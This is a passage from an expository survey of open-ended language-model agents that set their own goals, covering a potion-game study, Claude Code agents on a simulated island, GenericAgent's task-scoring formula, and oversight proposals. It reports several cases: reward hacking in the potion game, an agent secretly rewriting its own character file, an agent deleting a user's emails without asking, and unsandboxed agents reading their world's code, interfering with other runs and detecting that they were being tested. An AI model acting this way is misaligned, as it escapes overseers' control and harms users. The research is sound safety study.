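*Reward Function Design* describes another way a single reward can fail, even if its designer writes it correctly. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans by a learned estimate of value, like v in OaK, rather than by the reward. Training makes this estimate consistent with the reward in familiar situations, but the estimate can be wrong in new ones. An open-ended agent is supposed to keep finding new situations, so it would have to rely on the estimate where it is least reliable.

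## What language-model agents do when they choose their own goals

An OaK agent would set its own subproblems, but it would still have a single reward function throughout its lifetime. Some researchers have recently run agents without a reward function. They give a language model several options, or just a world to act in, and record what it chooses to do. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything it learns has to be stored in its prompt or files.

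### Choosing between six potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a game about brewing potions. Each of six potions has a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each turn, the player picks ingredients for one potion and sees whether the flask fills. The potions are assigned for 12 practice turns, then the player chooses them freely for 144 turns. Afterward, the player takes a surprise test on all six recipes, plus two new ones that can be worked out from the others. Players receive nothing for learning the recipes.

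The researchers compared 175 people from an earlier study with five models from 2025, each of which played a text version 50 times. One of the models, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments so that it would imitate people.

To measure how widely a player spread its choices, the researchers used entropy. If pᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

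This is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who picks all six equally often. These are the averages, with test scores for the six familiar potions only:

| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct in the test | Picked the same potion again | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
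| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it for the rest of the game. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing exactly one of the six recipes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, the first on the list, but usually didn't find its recipe.

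Molinaro and colleagues call GPT-5's pattern reward hacking. That seems too strong, because the game's only reward is a full flask, and a player who thinks the point is to fill flasks should repeat a recipe that works. But misunderstanding the point of the game can't explain everything. GPT-5's choices hardly changed when the prompt told it to act like the university students in the original study. A later model, GPT-5.4, played on a copy of the website with the instructions that people had read, and it picked the same potion again 84% of the time, whether or not its recipe worked.

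Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people and learned more recipes than they did. But its runs varied much less, with a standard deviation in test scores of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for people. Many copies of such a model may therefore explore little more than one copy does.

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC assume that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. The potion game is only indirect evidence against this, because those systems use a model to judge task descriptions, and a model could do that well but still manage its own practice badly. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that matching people's choices isn't always desirable.

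### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues gave their agents far more freedom. They built a simulated island, which no model could have seen in training, with platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent reads the position of every object as text and has six commands: move, stop, jump, pick up, place and throw.

The agent is an ordinary coding assistant, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. Each session starts with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stops, it receives an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wants. Every hour, the system clears the conversation and puts the objects back. The agent keeps its files, which include a diary and a list of things it has learned. Thirteen agents each ran for 30 hours.

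The agents all started from the same state, and most of them stacked cubes, climbed platforms and laid out patterns, but their histories differed a lot. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, bowled the rock at ten blocks and built a heart as a memorial to the ring, which it had thrown into the sea. Agent 12 drew a figure on the ground in 25 sessions in a row, checking its notes each time to choose a new one.

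Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four features that scholars associate with play: self-imposed rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. They leave open whether the agents enjoy anything, and they didn't investigate what inside the model produces the behaviour.

The prompts contained no instruction to build, play or experiment, but they did encourage activity. One file described the agent as curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Removing this file and shortening the other instructions made no clear difference to the range of activities in five further runs. However, these runs kept the template for the list of things learned. The template includes instructions to label untested ideas as hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute them, so an agent that follows it has a reason to experiment.

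Changing the model and its coding assistant had a larger effect. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 took up far fewer activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and as a group they spent more time editing their files or resting.

Most of the goals the agents chose on the new island, such as bowling, constellations and Christmas trees, came from human culture, which the model had learned from its training data. The agents still had to find out for themselves how this particular world works.

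### What the agents learned from playing

The researchers then gave each agent one hour to pursue an assigned goal and compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 new ones. When told to build as many five-block towers as possible, eight experienced agents and two new ones built more than two. The twelve cubes are only enough for two such towers, so building more requires knowing that the rock creates new cubes when it hits something hard. Experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on top of the Spire, the highest point on the island, compared with 3.5 for new agents. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

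To check whether the notes were responsible, the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from agent 2's files. The agent then built two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals stayed about the same. Agent 7 had been building towers by throwing because of a false note that the "place" command couldn't stack blocks reliably. Deleting that note improved the agent's performance.

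Six agents discovered a technique that the researchers didn't know about. A block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground, because it keeps part of the agent's speed. The coding tool that wrote the simulation had added this rule without being asked. When the researchers deleted the technique from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one minute to throw a block onto the Spire.

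These tests are good evidence that the agents learned usable skills from goals they had set themselves. They don't show that free choice is better than assigned practice, because no group spent 30 hours practising assigned tasks.

### Agents that must name their next task

Other researchers tell the agent outright to come up with a task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that could read and write files and run code. At the start of each run, the agent read its notes and proposed a task, which it then tried to do.

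The agent solved its own tasks well but chose rather dull ones. Over several runs without a user, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. The agent also repeated tasks when it failed to record them or recorded only the result. Its tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to record the task, action and outcome together. These are informal observations of one small model, and a larger model might choose better.

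GenericAgent, a 2026 system for automating work on a computer, uses an explicit formula. When its user is away, it can list possible tasks for extending its collection of skills and give each a score:

S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I

B stands for breadth, D for depth, U for usefulness and I for innovation. A language model estimates U and I on a scale from 1 to 10. The system calculates the other two from its records:

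B = 10 × max(0, 1 − n/(n̄ + 1))
D = 10 × u/(u_max + 1)

Here n is the number of skills in the task's category, n̄ is the average number of skills per category, u is how often the agent has used the skill in question, and u_max is how often it has used its most-used skill.

Suppose the agent has eight skills for websites, six for data and one for audio, so n̄ is 5. Its most-used skill, a program that collects prices from websites, has run 19 times. With made-up estimates for usefulness and innovation, two candidate tasks score as follows:

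| Candidate task | B | D | U | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the price collector | 0 | 9.5 | 8 | 2 | 4.7 |
| Learn to transcribe interviews | 8.3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |

The agent learns to transcribe interviews. If the designers had swapped the weights for breadth and depth, the price collector would have won, 5.65 to 4.67.

GenericAgent can propose any goal that a language model can describe and that it can attempt with its tools, whereas XLand's goals could mention only relations that its designers had listed. GenericAgent's designers instead influence its choices through the four criteria and their weights, which determine what the agent does with its free time. None of the criteria rewards a pointless but enjoyable project like parking in every space of a car park, so such a project could be chosen only if the language model scored it highly for usefulness or innovation.

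GenericAgent can adjust the weights of the criteria it uses to score tasks. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the system cuts the weight of the criterion that contributed most to the score by 10%. If a task scored below 5 but the agent used the skill more than five times, the system raises the weight by 10%. With the starting weights, however, a completely new skill can't score above 8, because its depth is 0. The penalty therefore can't apply at first to new skills, which are the most likely to turn out useless. The designers say they don't yet have enough long-term data to show that the adjustment works.

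### Choosing goals for a lifetime

An agent that chooses goals for years has to remember its past projects. Written notes were enough on the island, at least for 30 hours, and helped agent 12 avoid drawing the same figure twice. But mistakes in the notes also persisted. Agent 12 had written that jumping was useless for climbing and not worth trying, and it never got onto a raised platform.

The notes also kept growing at a roughly steady rate, and agents rarely deleted anything. At that rate, ten years of notes would be about 2,900 times as long as those from a 30-hour run. Every hour, the agent reloads its whole list of things learned. GenericAgent keeps only a short index in context and looks up the rest when needed, which should help, but people still have to merge its overlapping skill categories and retire outdated skills.

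The agent also needs to drop goals that are no longer worth pursuing. Molinaro and colleagues tested this with another game, in which the player fills nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Each net holds only one kind of animal, and switching means starting the net again. The number of each animal on offer keeps changing, so switching is sometimes the best move. People tend to persist too long. GPT-5 persisted even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 runs. Centaur switched too readily and filled about 20 nets on average, compared with 39 for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people, although its training data may have included the public results of the original human study.

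The island is a poor test of whether agents abandon their goals, because nothing built there lasts more than an hour and an agent loses little by dropping a project. It is also a poor test of whether agents can stay active on their own, because Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets partly in response to agents becoming less active after a few hours and often falling into idle loops.

People change their standards as they get older or learn more. One island agent did this on a small scale. It had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then worked out that the cubes hadn't had time to leave its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under a stricter rule. GenericAgent can change the weights of its criteria but has no procedure for adding a new one. None of these experiments shows an agent revising its standards over months, let alone improving them.

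### Why self-chosen goals are hard to oversee

An agent that can change its standards may change them for the worse. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, relay a report about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. It scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character, and it took two weeks for anyone to notice that its behaviour had drifted. (The island agents had a similar file, with a note telling them not to edit it.)

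In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory system discarded an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely. The agent was doing an assigned job, so the case is weaker evidence about self-chosen goals, but any agent that must compress its memory to keep running could lose an instruction in the same way.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) described the underlying problem several years earlier in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They distinguished between what a designer hopes for, what the system rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. For example, people use birth control although evolution rewards reproduction. The designer of an open-ended system has only indirect influence over what it produces, a role they compared to regulating an economy.

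A goal that an agent learned in training may also cause unwanted behavior in a new setting. Hughes and colleagues list this problem, called goal misgeneralization, among the risks of open-ended agents. Human hunger, for example, helped people survive when food was scarce, but contributes to obesity where food is plentiful. Ecoffet and colleagues add that such a mismatch can also be good, because much of what people value, including art and justice, came from going beyond what evolution rewarded. But a designer can't tell in advance whether an agent's mismatch will be good or harmful.

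Sheth and colleagues connect the problem of oversight to the definition of open-endedness itself. Suppose an inspector examines a system at time t and then learns nothing more about it. By the novelty condition, the system will always go on to produce something that the inspector would find harder to predict. Let R(A) be the harm that the inspector expects from artifact A, and ε the most harm that is acceptable. Inspection fails if

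R(A) ≤ ε but R(A′) > ε

for some later artifact A′. This describes the danger without showing that it will occur, because unpredictable artifacts can be harmless. The learnability condition is also some help to the inspector, since continuing to watch the system makes later artifacts easier to predict.

Even continuous inspection requires people to understand what they see. Hughes and colleagues point out that people can't properly supervise a system if its products become too complex for them to learn from. By the paper's definition, the system is then no longer open-ended for those people.

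Strict limits can also prevent discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine one society in which scientists study and share whatever they like and another in which a central agency controls all research. The first may spread instructions for making weapons, while the second may discover very little. Sheth and colleagues go further and claim that no system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once, but they support this with examples rather than a proof. Some limits seem to do little to hold agents back. The island agents had no internet access beyond the model itself, and they still found plenty to do.

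### Ways of steering

One proposal is for people to guide the agent as it works. Hughes and colleagues add that the system should bring unexpected and possibly important results to people's attention. When a user asked the agent in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* for more novel tasks, it adjusted its next task sensibly, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared. Storing every request automatically would fix that fault, though Nachkov and colleagues didn't test it.

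Constant guidance takes a lot of human time, so Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's preferences and using it to guide the search. The potion experiment is a reason to check an ordinary language model's judgments against people's before using it for this.

Ecoffet and colleagues also propose testing whether a search can find useful things without ever trying dangerous ones. In the simplest version, a robot has to discover as many new behaviours as possible without trying one that makes it crash into a wall. This is difficult because the system has to recognise a bad idea before acting on it. They offer no results and say they have few confident recommendations. They find some hope in animal breeding, since people bred tame foxes within 30 generations. Their less hopeful example is the cane toad, which people brought to Australia to solve a problem. It failed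 to solve the problem and caused ecological havoc.

They also suggest starting several runs from the same point and seeing how far they diverge. The 13 island agents come close to such a test, although Cloos and colleagues ran them for a different purpose. Someone who had seen a few of the runs could have predicted that another agent would probably stack cubes and climb, but not that agent 12 would spend most of its time drawing.

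Sheth and colleagues propose using lightweight monitors to check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors, limiting how much each new product may differ from the last, and continuing safety training as the agent changes. They present these as research directions, not tested solutions.

The evidence for containment is more direct. In early island runs without a sandbox, agents read the source code of their world and interfered with other runs. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then cut the agents off from other files and the network, which dealt with these problems. A simulated island is easy to seal off, but an agent that manages someone's email needs outside access to be useful.

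People can also intervene by reading an agent's written memory and deleting some of its notes. On the island, these deletions removed particular skills and left most others intact. But the researchers deleted techniques rather than goals, and an agent can rediscover what it has lost. Two of the 13 new agents built more than two towers, so they must have found the rock technique within their first hour.
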